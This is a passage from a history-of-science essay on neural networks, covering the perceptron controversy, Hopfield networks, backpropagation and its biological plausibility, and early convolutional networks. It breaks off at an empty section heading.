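Rosenblatt's perceptron already has an intermediate layer and, with enough association units, can represent any classification, so the exclusive-or proof doesn't apply to it. Minsky and Papert therefore had to restrict the machine before they could prove anything about its limits, since, as they wrote, "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory."

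Minsky and Papert restricted how much of the retina could feed into each association unit, because they thought parallel computation was interesting only if the machine built its answer from simple, local pieces of information. In one version of the theory they limited the number of retinal points connected to each unit, and called the largest number for any unit the "order" of the perceptron. In another they limited the diameter of the patch containing those points. Rosenblatt's machines were mostly of low order. An association unit in the Mark I could receive at most 40 connections from the 400 photocells.

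Parity is the task of deciding whether the number of lit points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that at least one association unit has to see the whole retina, however large it is. In outline, the argument is:

1. Suppose a perceptron computes parity on a retina of n points, and no association unit sees more than k of them.
2. Shuffling the points doesn't change how many are lit, so a copy of the perceptron with its points shuffled also computes parity. Add up the totals from the copies for every possible shuffle. The sum is still positive for odd patterns and negative for even ones, but it now depends only on m, the number of lit points.
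3. Because no unit sees more than k points, this sum is a polynomial in m of degree k or less.
4. The sum has to change sign each time m goes up by one, from 0 to n. That makes n changes of sign, which require a polynomial of degree n or more. So k must be n.

Exclusive-or is parity on a retina of two points.

The result depends heavily on the restriction. If each unit can be connected to all n points of the retina, n units are enough to compute parity. The first fires when at least one point is lit, the second when at least two are, and so on, and their weights alternate between +1 and −1. The weighted sum is 1 for odd patterns and 0 for even ones, so a response unit with a threshold of one half classifies every pattern correctly. The Mark I's retina would require 400 such association units, and the machine had 512. But each would need a connection from every photocell, so none would compute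 a local feature.

Connectedness is the task of deciding whether the lit points form a single piece. The order it requires keeps growing as the retina grows. Minsky and Papert found that, on a retina of 100 by 100 points whose opposite edges join up, the task requires units that each take input from many hundreds of points.

Their proof for units with a limited diameter compares four figures. Each can be drawn with three long horizontal bars, one above another, and a short link at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. If both links go up, the bottom bar is separate, and if both go down, the top bar is separate. If one goes up and the other down, all three bars form one piece.

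When the bars are long enough, no association unit can see both ends. Let T be the response unit's total when both links go up, a the change in the total when the left link moves down, and b the change when the right link does. The perceptron then has to satisfy:

T < 0, T + a > 0, T + b > 0, T + a + b < 0

The first three conditions make a and b positive. T + a is already positive, so adding b can't make it negative, and the fourth condition fails. This is essentially the exclusive-or proof again, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

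Minsky and Papert stressed that an ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily. To test for connectedness, for example, it can find one lit point, erase it along with everything joined to it, and check whether anything is left.

Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several trainable layers. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called testing that judgement an important research problem.

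David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, one connected and one not, and it is almost impossible to tell by eye which is which. Block wrote that Rosenblatt wanted to approximate human perception and would tend to disapprove of a machine that went beyond it.

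Olazaran regards this as a convenient argument. When a network worked well, its builders didn't have to care whether brains worked the same way, and when it failed they could say that people fail too. But Rosenblatt had been calling the perceptron a brain model for years, and Block's answer on parity seems logically right to me, since a model of human vision shouldn't have to count dots.

It is less convincing on connectedness. People easily see that two separate discs are two objects, and Rosenblatt himself had listed the problem of separating a figure from its background among "the most baffling impediments" to his theory.

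### Who had already left

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, and the dates they gave don't fit the familiar story that Rosenblatt made wild claims, *Perceptrons* exposed them, and research on neural networks then collapsed.

At Stanford, Widrow's group could train the first layer of a two-layer network as long as the second stayed fixed. When both layers could change, it had procedures that worked in some experiments but no general rule. Widrow said they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By 1965 or 1966 the same learning rule was working very well in antennas that reduce their sensitivity in the direction of a jamming signal, so the group concentrated on those instead.

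The SRI group was running out of money and ideas at about the same time. Rosen and his colleague Nils Nilsson both said they had never found a way to train more than one layer. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. They later built a mobile robot called Shakey.

Two of the three main groups that Olazaran studied had therefore given up on neural networks about three years before the book came out. Minsky's arguments may still have influenced these groups, because he had been making his case publicly since the late 1950s and had consulted at SRI. The researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that the arguments had an effect, but said they also left because they couldn't get a second layer to learn.

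Rosenblatt carried on with his work at Cornell, where he was assembling a perceptron that was supposed to see, hear and speak. It filled a large room and was called Tobermory, after the talking cat in a short story by Saki.

### Where the money went

According to Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, its grants at the time were around $40,000 or $50,000. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or millions. In the early 1960s ARPA set up a few centres of excellence in symbolic AI, and from 1964 it provided about three-quarters of American AI funding for ten years. The money also paid for computers. The SRI group didn't get a computer for its network simulations until 1964.

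Denicoff told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" *Perceptrons* appeared. Yovits, once his main supporter, thought a much larger perceptron would have been pointless because the technology wasn't ready and researchers were losing interest. Growth in American science funding also slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget required the research it funded to have a direct military use. Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, blamed the amendment for the loss of grants once worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Olazaran couldn't establish exactly when the cuts began. Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

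Researchers in symbolic AI stood to gain from the decline of neural networks. *Computers and Thought* (1963), the most important early collection of AI papers, left networks out because its editors considered the progress "barely discernible". Minsky told Olazaran that he and Papert began their study when network researchers were "trying to get money to build bigger machines". After 1969 many people took the theorems about restricted, single-layer machines to show the limits of neural networks in general. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic approach, although by then very few people had the funding to develop one.

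Olazaran concludes that neither side had an intrinsically better case, and that Minsky and Papert won because they had stronger allies, including ARPA and the digital computer. This is persuasive about their "intuitive judgement", which they had not proved, but less so about the rest of their case. Their theorems are true regardless of who funded the work, and his own interviews show that network researchers themselves recognized the failure to train several layers as a real obstacle.

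### Papert's version

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, retold the history as the story of Snow White. Two sister sciences, one based on the brain and the other on computer programs, get on well until "Lord DARPA" arrives with his money (ARPA had since added "Defense" to its name). The programming sister wants all of it, so she sends Minsky and Papert to kill her rival. They bring back a heart as proof, but it is a pig's. The pig's heart stands for their actual result, which showed only the limits of one-layer networks.

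Papert admitted there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky had thought money and effort were going to waste on misleading applications. But he said that more than half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons can do, and that its purpose was to find out which tasks suit which machines. In his view, AI researchers treated any limitation as a reason to reject networks altogether because they were used to looking for one universal mechanism.

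By 1988 neural networks were fashionable again, so Papert had reason to play down the attack. In 1969 he and Minsky had described their motive as a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a misconception before it could trouble AI. Still, Papert's account fits the mathematics, since the theorems concern particular tasks and restrictions.

Papert also disputed the idea that researchers in the 1960s lacked powerful enough computers. He thought the influential demonstrations of the 1980s could easily have run on the machines of 1970. If he was right, the lack of a good training method probably held networks back more than the hardware did. Papert, however, attributed their later revival mainly to changes in intellectual fashion.

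### Hype and its costs

The publicity of 1958 lost Rosenblatt some respect among scientists and made him easier for opponents to criticize. But it doesn't explain the decline very well, because Widrow's group also gave up on neural networks, even though he had presented ADALINE as an adaptive circuit rather than a brain.

Symbolic AI also attracted extravagant publicity without losing its funding straight away. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years, though Minsky denied saying it. Rosen thought much of the article, which also covered Shakey, was rubbish, but he was pleased with the attention it brought. The failure to train several layers is a better explanation than publicity for why the Stanford and SRI groups left, and ARPA's preference for symbolic AI helps explain why so few others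 took their place.

ARPA's support for Shakey didn't last either. Funding for robotics fell sharply in the 1970s, and in Britain the mathematician James Lighthill published a damaging report on the field in 1973.

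## The revival of the 1980s and the objection from neuroscience

Only a few people kept working on neural networks through the 1970s. Interest returned in the 1980s, partly because a physicist found a new use for networks with loops, and partly because several researchers found a way to train hidden layers, which the groups at Stanford and SRI had failed to do. Neuroscientists soon objected that real neurons couldn't learn by that method, and they were still arguing about it in 2026.

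### Hopfield's memory

John Hopfield, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology and Bell Laboratories, wondered whether a large collection of simple neurons might compute something useful without a designer, much as magnetism arises from the interactions of many atoms. He applied the idea to memory in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). He wanted a system that could retrieve the full reference of a physics article from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)", even if the name was misspelled as "Vannier".

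Each of Hopfield's units is either on (1) or off (0), and it can connect to every other unit in both directions. The model stores a pattern by setting the weight between two units to +1 if they are in the same state in that pattern and to −1 if they are in different states. To store several patterns, it adds up the weights for each one. Recall can start from any state. At random moments, each unit adds up its weights from the units that are on, then turns on if the total is positive and off if it is negative.

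Suppose five units have stored the pattern 1 0 1 0 1, and the network starts from a damaged copy, 1 1 1 0 0, in which units 2 and 5 are wrong:

| Unit that updates | Its total | State afterwards | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 |
| Unit 5 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so it turns on | 1 1 1 0 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so it turns off | 1 0 1 0 1 | −3 |

No unit now has a reason to change, so the network stays in the stored pattern.

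The last column explains why recall always comes to rest. Hopfield defined an "energy" for every state, using the mathematics of magnets. For each pair of units that are both on, subtract the weight between them:

E = −Σ TᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ (over all pairs of units)

Here V is a unit's state and T is the weight between two units. When one unit changes by ΔV, the energy changes by −ΔV times that unit's total input. A unit turns on only when its total input is positive and turns off only when it is negative, so the energy falls either way. Because the number of states is finite, the energy must eventually stop falling. The stored patterns sit at low points, like valleys, and a damaged copy lies on the slope above one of them.

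Hopfield found that a network of N units can hold about 0.15N random patterns before recall becomes poor. In a 100-unit network, five patterns were nearly always stable, but with 15, about half came back with fewer than five errors and the rest drifted to something quite different. Adding still more makes every memory irretrievable, unless the network has some way of forgetting. When Hopfield capped each weight at ±3, the network kept its recent memories and lost the old ones. The network can also settle into patterns that were never stored. When he ran a 30-unit network with five stored memories from random starting states, about 10 percent of the runs ended in a stable pattern with no obvious meaning.

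Hopfield took the biology seriously, but loosely. He pointed out that perceptrons mostly sent signals forwards and needed all their units to work in step, although there was no evidence of such a clock in the brain. His own units updated at random times, and a rule like Hebb's could produce the weights. The energy argument does need the weight from one unit to another to equal the weight in the reverse direction, which is a lot to ask of real synapses. So he also simulated 30 units with random, unequal weights, and they still usually settled into one of a few states. He was looking for behaviour that doesn't depend on the details, just as sound waves need colliding molecules but don't much care which force makes them collide. This is a good reason to think that a brain could store memories in this way. Hopfield had no recordings from animals to show that one does. (His network later earned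 him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.)

### Backpropagation on a chain of three units

Hopfield's storage rule sets the weights directly from the patterns, so it doesn't help with a hidden unit whose correct output is unknown. Backpropagation uses the hidden unit's effect on the network's output to calculate what the unit should have done.

The smallest network that needs it is a chain, in which an input x feeds a hidden unit h through a weight w₁, and h feeds an output y through a weight w₂. To keep the arithmetic short, let both units pass on their totals unchanged. Take x = 2, w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.5. Then

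h = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and y = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

Suppose the output should have been 0.7. The error e is 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the second weight changes by the Widrow–Hoff rule, the error times the input to that weight:

Δw₂ = 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.024

The first weight needs an error for the hidden unit. Raising h by a small amount raises y by half as much, because w₂ is 0.5. The hidden unit's share of the error is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the same rule gives

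Δw₁ = 0.1 × (0.4 × 0.5) × 2 = 0.04

The new weights are 0.34 and 0.524, and the output rises from 0.3 to about 0.356. In a longer chain, the hidden unit's error passes back through the next weight in the same way. If a hidden unit feeds several others, its error is the sum of the errors they pass back. Practical networks also need units that apply a nonlinear activation function to their totals, and each such unit multiplies the error by the slope of that function. The 1969 perceptron units used a sudden step, which has no useful slope, so the designers of the 1980s replaced it with a smooth S-shaped curve.

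Several people had found the method earlier. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the general calculation in 1970, without neural networks in mind, and the American Paul Werbos later proposed using it to train them. In Japan, Shun'ichi Amari had described a related way of training several layers in 1967. David Parker and Yann LeCun found versions independently in the 1980s. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a letter of about four pages in *Nature*, made the method famous.

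The letter supported its argument with two small demonstrations. In one, a network with six inputs and only two hidden units learned to detect whether a row of ones and zeros was the same read from either end. Each hidden unit gave equal and opposite weights to the two inputs at matching distances from the centre, so a symmetrical row cancelled to zero. Learning this took 1,425 passes through all 64 possible rows.

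The other demonstration used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to name the relative. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it got the other four right. The input didn't include anyone's nationality or age, but one hidden unit had come to separate the two nationalities and another the generations. Rosenblatt's machines couldn't learn such distinctions in this way because their association units had fixed connections. However, the test had only four questions, and the two trees had an unusually tidy structure.

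Rumelhart and colleagues ended by saying that the procedure, in its current form, was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". They thought their results made it worth looking for a more plausible procedure that would achieve the same thing.

### Minds made of connections

The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland led the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group, which published two influential volumes in 1986. The group proposed that the mind works through large numbers of simple units acting on one another at the same time, with knowledge stored in the strengths of the connections and each memory spread over many units. One of their arguments was that the brain must do a great deal in parallel because neurons are slow. Neurons need several thousandths of a second to respond, yet people recognize a face or a word in about half a second, which leaves time for only roughly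 a hundred steps in a row.

The timing argument is sound, but it applies to any highly parallel system, including many that look nothing like the group's networks. The group's stronger evidence was psychological. For instance, one network learning the past tenses of English verbs went through a period of putting regular endings on irregular verbs, as young children do.

The British psychologist Donald Broadbent replied in 1985 that such models concerned only the brain's hardware, because a system that stored one memory in each place could do the same computations. According to Olazaran, Rumelhart and McClelland answered that psychologists also want to know how long a computation takes and how it breaks down under load, and two systems that give the same answers can differ in both. The models were therefore unusual as brain models. They were loosely based on neurons but judged mostly by experiments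 on people, so a mistake about synapses didn't necessarily refute them.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known attack on connectionism in 1988. They argued that anyone who can think that Mary loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Mary, because thoughts have parts that recombine. In a symbolic system, this ability follows from the structure. In a network, they said, units only excite and inhibit one another, so a network could be capable of the first thought but not the second. At best, networks might be how the brain implements a symbolic system. Connectionists such as Paul Smolensky replied that a pattern of activity over many units can encode who loves and who is loved, and that a network can operate on such patterns without containing separate symbols. Others doubted that human thought is so orderly, since people who readily accept "lions eat people" may reject "people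 eat lions". Today's language models can process both sentences about Mary and Paul, which shows that a trained network can recombine parts. This doesn't fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, because they wanted to know why minds *must* have this ability, and a network has it only if training happens to produce it.

### Crick's objection

Francis Crick, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA and then turned to neuroscience, contributed a chapter on the anatomy of the cortex to the PDP volumes. But in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he called most of these networks "unrealistic in important respects".

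The chain shows Crick's main difficulty with backpropagation. The change to w₁ was 0.1 × (0.4 × 0.5) × 2, where 0.5 is w₂, the strength of a synapse further along the chain. If w₂ had been −0.5 and the output had still been 0.4 too low, w₁ would have had to fall by 0.04 instead of rising. Even the direction of the change at w₁ therefore depends on information about w₂. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) summarize Crick's point in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*. To deliver that information, they explain, signals would apparently have to travel rapidly back along the axon from each of its synapses, against the normal direction of its pulses.

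Stephen Grossberg, a mathematician who modelled the brain, had already named this the weight transport problem. Rumelhart also raised it in work with David Zipser. They suggested sending errors back through a separate set of connections and changing each backward connection by the same amount as its forward partner. If each pair starts out equal, this is exactly backpropagation. But as *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* points out, the brain would still need two sets of synapses with identical strengths. Anatomists find two-way connections in the cortex more often than chance would produce, but *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes that they aren't always present, and that the two directions don't match precisely in strength or even in sign.

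Other objections concern the signals themselves. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists two: synapses lack any error signal, and real neurons send pulses, which have no well-defined slope to multiply by. Timing is also a problem. In the chain, the error arrives only after the signal has reached the output, and by then the next sight or sound may have replaced the original activity in a brain, according to von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*.

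An experiment in 1997 seemed to offer a way round Crick's objection. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, weakened the output synapses of neurons in small living networks and found that the weakening spread back to the same cells' input synapses. The press release (Newswise, 1997) introduced the work by explaining how artificial networks learn by "back-prop". The shared name suggested a closer similarity than the result supported. Signals do travel back along axons, but Lillicrap and colleagues report that they are orders of magnitude slower than ordinary nerve activity and far too slow for this kind of learning.

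### Random feedback

Timothy Lillicrap and his co-workers then showed that the backward weights needn't match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, sends the error back through fixed random weights.

In the chain, this means replacing the 0.5 in the backward step with a random number b. If b is 0.3, w₁ rises by 0.024 instead of 0.04, which is slower but in the right direction. If b is −0.3, w₁ falls and the output gets worse. Eventually w₁ drops below zero, which makes h negative, so the ordinary rule for w₂ lowers w₂ until it is negative too. Along the way, the output sinks to about −0.3. But w₂ now has the same sign as b, which has stayed fixed throughout, so the corrections to w₁ help. With small enough steps, the chain reaches its target of 0.7 with weights of about −0.81 and −0.43.

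In a large network, the teaching signal from feedback alignment agrees only partly with the one backpropagation would send, but this is enough for the network to learn. Lillicrap and colleagues measured the angle between the two signals. It began at about 90 degrees, no better than chance, and shrank quickly without reaching zero. On handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.1 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for backpropagation, averaged over 20 runs. Randomly removing half of the connections in each direction raised feedback alignment's error rate only to 2.4 percent.

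This showed that learning in several layers does not require an exact copy of the forward weights, but it did not produce a serious rival to backpropagation. Random feedback does worse as networks get deeper, and *Meta-learning biologically plausible plasticity rules with random feedback pathways* reports that it also struggles with small training sets and convolutional layers. *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* states that the most important requirement is for each backward weight to have the right sign, and proposes using the neurons' own pulses to bring the backward weights into line with the forward weights.

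Noise offers another way to estimate w₂. If a random fluctuation raises h by 0.1 and y rises by 0.05 as a result, w₂ is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026) applies this to whole layers, estimating each weight from how far two units fluctuate together. Nothing has to travel back along the axon, but some mechanism still has to observe both units and compare their fluctuations.

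A third line of work abandons the gradient that backpropagation computes. *Diffusing Blame* (2026), for example, spreads the error through separate excitatory and inhibitory populations, which is more realistic because real neurons don't switch between exciting and inhibiting others. The paper tests this method on simulated physical tasks and a survival game. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* finds that such alternatives are more realistic but usually perform worse, have less depth or handle a narrower range of tasks.

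### The case for something similar in the brain

In 2020 Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and three colleagues argued in the review *Backpropagation and the brain* that the cortex may approximate backpropagation. They suggested that feedback connections slightly change a neuron's activity, and that its synapses learn from the difference. Suppose feedback raises h in the chain from 0.6 to 0.62. The synapse at w₁ could multiply this difference of 0.02 by its own input and strengthen itself accordingly, using only information available at the cell. The brain could therefore represent an error without a special error signal. But the feedback must change h in the right direction, so the feedback connections have to carry some information about w₂.

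The review also argued that since following gradients works so well in artificial networks, evolution would probably favour "getting as close as possible to computing the gradients" (quoted in Yuan, 2020, *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation*). This is a reasonable guess, but evolution can only improve on mechanisms that cells already have, and an animal that inherits much of its wiring may not need the most powerful general learning method.

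Much recent theory places the missing signals in the dendrites. In a model that von Hünerbein and colleagues describe, a neuron's dendrite predicts what the cell body will do. A teaching input pulls the cell body away from this prediction, and the synapses on the dendrite change in proportion to the mismatch. This is close to the Widrow–Hoff rule, with the target and the actual output both inside one cell. Von Hünerbein and colleagues also argue that dendritic compartments are necessary for powerful learning from local signals. Their models show that dendrites could provide the missing signals, but experiments are needed to find out whether real dendrites do.

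Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT carried out the most direct experiment so far, which *Nature* published in February 2026. Researchers usually don't know what a given neuron contributes to a skill, so they don't know what its error signal should be. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this by deciding the contribution themselves, as they describe in the preprint *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. They picked two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex and connected them by computer to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mice received a reward when the pattern reached the target, and by MIT's account they learned the task within a week.

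While the mice practised, the experimenters compared activity near each cell body with activity far out on the same cell's dendrite. In all six mice, when the pattern was moving towards the target, the dendrites of the helpful neurons were relatively more active and those of the unhelpful neurons relatively less. The relationship reversed when the pattern was moving away. A single signal broadcast to every cell, as dopamine is usually thought to provide, would have affected both groups alike.

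In terms of the chain, one group of neurons had a positive w₂ and the other a negative one, and their dendrites received signals of opposite sign, as backpropagation would require. But those weights existed only in the experimenters' computer, so no axon could have carried them back. The mouse's brain must have learned them another way, perhaps by relating its activity to the movement of the pattern. The result is therefore good evidence that individual neurons receive teaching signals suited to them, but much weaker evidence that the brain computes those signals by backpropagation.

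The effects were also modest. A computer using the dendritic signals correctly predicted whether a trial was about to succeed 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Unlike the signals in the textbook method, these reflected whether the error was growing or shrinking rather than its size. When Francioni and colleagues switched on inhibitory cells that act on the dendrites, the signals disappeared and learning suffered. But those cells also made the neurons less active overall, which may have contributed to the poorer learning. The experimenters leave open how much the signals change synapses and how much they only take part in the current computation.

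*Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, another study of mice, makes that last possibility harder to dismiss. The mice had to adjust the direction of their licks. After some mistakes they tried again, towards the correct spout, and after others they gave up, so the experimenters could separate the mistake from the correction. Some of the dendritic activity was associated with the correction. Activity that follows an error may therefore be part of the next movement rather than a signal that guides changes in the synapses.

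So Crick was right about the 1986 procedure. No one has found a mechanism that sends exact forward weights back through a brain, and even defenders of backpropagation now propose approximations. He was also right that this matters for anyone who offers a trained network as a model of how animals learn. But it no longer follows that brains can't learn from errors in several layers at once, because learning doesn't need exact weights, and at least some neurons in mice receive signals that fit their individual roles. Researchers don't yet know whether these signals approximate a gradient or whether they work the same way outside one small region of the cortex.

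### Selling the revival

NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1986, learned to read aloud and did more than any other network for the public image of backpropagation. It appeared on the American television programme *Today*. The network took seven letters at a time as input and used 80 hidden units to choose the sound of the middle one, and a speech synthesizer turned the choices into a voice. Olazaran reports that it reached 95 percent accuracy on its 1,024 training words after about 12 hours on a computer, and 78 percent on a continuation of the same text that it hadn't been trained on.

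Enthusiasts compared NETtalk with DECtalk, a commercial system built from hand-written rules. DECtalk pronounced English better, but it had taken about 15 years of research, while NETtalk had taken a summer. Dennis Klatt, whose work DECtalk was based on, objected that the part that turned letters into sounds had taken only three years. The comparison was also unfair because NETtalk did only that part and used a ready-made synthesizer for the rest. Nobody developed NETtalk into a product.

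Many researchers entered the field in the second half of the 1980s. A conference on neural networks drew 60 people in 1985, and one in San Diego in 1987 drew 1,500, with 25 companies showing products. Widrow, who had left the field two decades earlier, went to a meeting in Utah in 1986, heard a speaker mention something "Widrow" had done in 1963, and had to introduce himself. By the end of 1990 there were about 300 neural network vendors worldwide. The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* described universities turning graduate students away from full courses and industry spending millions.

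DARPA, the agency that had favoured symbolic AI in the 1960s, commissioned a study directed by Widrow, which led in 1988 to a proposal for $390 million over eight years. Jasper Lupo, the official who had sponsored the study, told a conference that the technology was "more important than the atom bomb". His agency was more careful and approved $33 million over 28 months, partly to find out whether networks could beat other methods at recognizing speech and military targets. Craig Fields, its deputy director of research, admitted that it was a gamble. He said that small networks did small things on small problems, and that the theory wasn't good enough to support the belief that "large neural nets on large problems will show large performance".

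Some of the press coverage was sceptical. In 1987 *The Economist* repeated a joke by Tomaso Poggio, who worked on machine vision at MIT, about a virus that infects brain scientists every 20 years. The virus had given them Gestalt psychology in the 1920s, cybernetics in the 1940s, perceptrons in the 1960s, and now connectionism. Poggio thought that networks might well fall out of favour, as perceptrons had, once the hype faded.

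By the mid-1990s, the results of neural network research were much narrower than the excitement of 1988 had suggested. Around 1990, companies and laboratories were trying networks on airline bookings, bank loans, sonar, cheque signatures and railway level crossings, and many of these projects were still experiments. A few became lasting successes. The San Diego company HNC sold banks a network that flagged suspicious card payments, a convolutional network read the amounts on cheques, and Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon played backgammon at about the level of the best human players. These tasks were all well defined, and the networks had plenty of examples to learn from or, in backgammon, could learn by playing against themselves. Continuous speech recognition, one of the goals DARPA had set, still relied mainly on other statistical methods. Fields's gamble on size eventually succeeded, but with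 networks far larger than anyone could have trained in 1988 and long after the proposed eight years would have ended.

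## How engineering moved away from neuroscience, 1989 to 2026

The network that read cheques in the 1990s probably drew more on brain research than any other commercial product of the neural network revival. Its design goes back to recordings from the brains of cats, but its designers had already dropped the parts of the biology that didn't help them. The people who developed deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) mostly justified their methods without mentioning the brain.

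### From the cat's cortex to the neocognitron

In 1958 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in a cat's visual cortex. They were using small round spots, which worked well on the retina, but the cortical cells didn't respond. After several hours with one cell, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot on it, and the cell "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel recalled in a passage quoted in *The life of the cortical column*. The cell was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's edge as it crossed the retina at a particular angle, not to the dot.

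Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, described 303 cells from 40 anaesthetized cats. They called 233 cells "simple". Light excites a simple cell in one part of its receptive field, the area where light affects the cell, and inhibits it in the part alongside, with a straight border between the two. The cell therefore responds best to a slit, an edge or a dark bar in one place and at one angle. Turning a slit by 5 or 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The other 70 cells were "complex". They also needed a line at a particular angle, but it could be anywhere in the receptive field.

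Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell collects signals from many simple cells that respond best to the same angle but cover slightly different places. They called their wiring diagrams "obviously tentative". They also saw that this arrangement could help an animal recognize a shape wherever it appears, without a separate detector for every position.

Kunihiko Fukushima, a researcher at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this suggestion into a network. In *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980), he argued that physiological experiments alone would hardly reveal how the brain recognizes patterns, and that a working model might provide a clue. His network alternates layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells". Each S-cell detects a feature in one place, as simple cells do. Each C-cell responds if any of a group of neighbouring S-cells does, which makes it less sensitive to position. The network stacks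 three such pairs of layers, so the last cells respond to whole shapes anywhere in the image.

The S-cells are arranged in planes, and all the cells in a plane respond to the same feature in different places. When a pattern appears, the most active S-cell in a neighbourhood strengthens its active inputs, and every other cell in its plane makes the same change. The training uses no labels. Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4 at random positions, 20 times each, and a different final cell came to respond to each digit, even when he shifted or distorted it. The network learned to distinguish all ten digits only with careful tuning. He thought it needed more planes, but his computer didn't have enough memory to try them.

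Fukushima meant the neocognitron as a brain model and acknowledged its weaknesses. Physiologists had found connections that reach complex cells without going through simple ones, so the hierarchy couldn't be entirely right. He also didn't know how real synapses could stay identical across a whole plane of cells. His best support was the orderly regrowth of nerve fibres from the retina, like that in the frog experiments at MIT, but such regrowth gives no reason to think that one synapse can copy what another has learned.

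### Convolution and the post office

Convolution applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. Suppose an image has four rows of four points, each either 0 for dark or 1 for light. The filter covers two rows and two columns, with weights of −1 in its left column and +1 in its right. It fits into the image in nine positions, and the weighted sums of the points at those positions form a three-by-three "feature map".

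| Image | Every row of the image | Every row of the feature map |
|---|---|---|
| Edge in the middle | 0 0 1 1 | 0 2 0 |
| Edge one point further right | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 2 |
| No edge | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 |

Where the filter straddles the edge, it covers two dark points and two light ones, and the total is −0 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. Anywhere else the total is 0. This is an artificial version of a simple cell with one inhibitory and one excitatory region. When the edge moves, the 2 moves with it. If the next layer averages each row of the map, it gets 2/3 for both of the images that contain an edge, so it no longer matters exactly where the edge was. (Practical networks average over small blocks, which only makes them tolerate small shifts.)

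The filter has four weights. Connecting all 16 points to each of nine units would take 144 weights, and the network would have to learn to detect edges again at each position. Rosenblatt's perceptron had this problem with squares and triangles on the untrained side of its retina.

Le Cun (now LeCun), Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained a network of this kind on handwritten digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York (*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, 1989). Each unit in the first hidden layer took its input from a five-by-five patch of pixels, and all 576 units in a feature map shared the same 26 weights, including the bias. As a result, the network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate numbers to learn. It misread 3.4 percent of the test digits. Rejecting the 5.7 percent with the least certain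 classifications reduced the error rate on the rest to 1 percent.

Le Cun and colleagues called their layers "reminiscent" of the neocognitron, but they didn't cite Hubel and Wiesel. They connected units to small patches because combining local features was known to work well for recognizing shapes, and they shared weights so that the network had fewer numbers to learn and would do better on new digits. They replaced Fukushima's unsupervised learning with backpropagation, which they considered more appropriate for sorting things into known classes. It didn't matter to them whether a cortex could share weights or use backpropagation. To trim the network, they used a method named "Optimal Brain Damage" to calculate which weights it could best do without.

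Two decades later, LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010), in *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*, placed these networks in a family of "Multi-Stage Hubel-Wiesel Architectures". They reported that one such system was reading more than 10 percent of all cheques in the United States by the late 1990s. LeCun and Bengio, in *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, traced the idea of connecting units to small patches of the input to the perceptron as well as to biology. The clearest debt to Hubel and Wiesel's studies of cats is the alternation of layers that detect features with layers that make their position less precise.

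### Methods and their stated reasons

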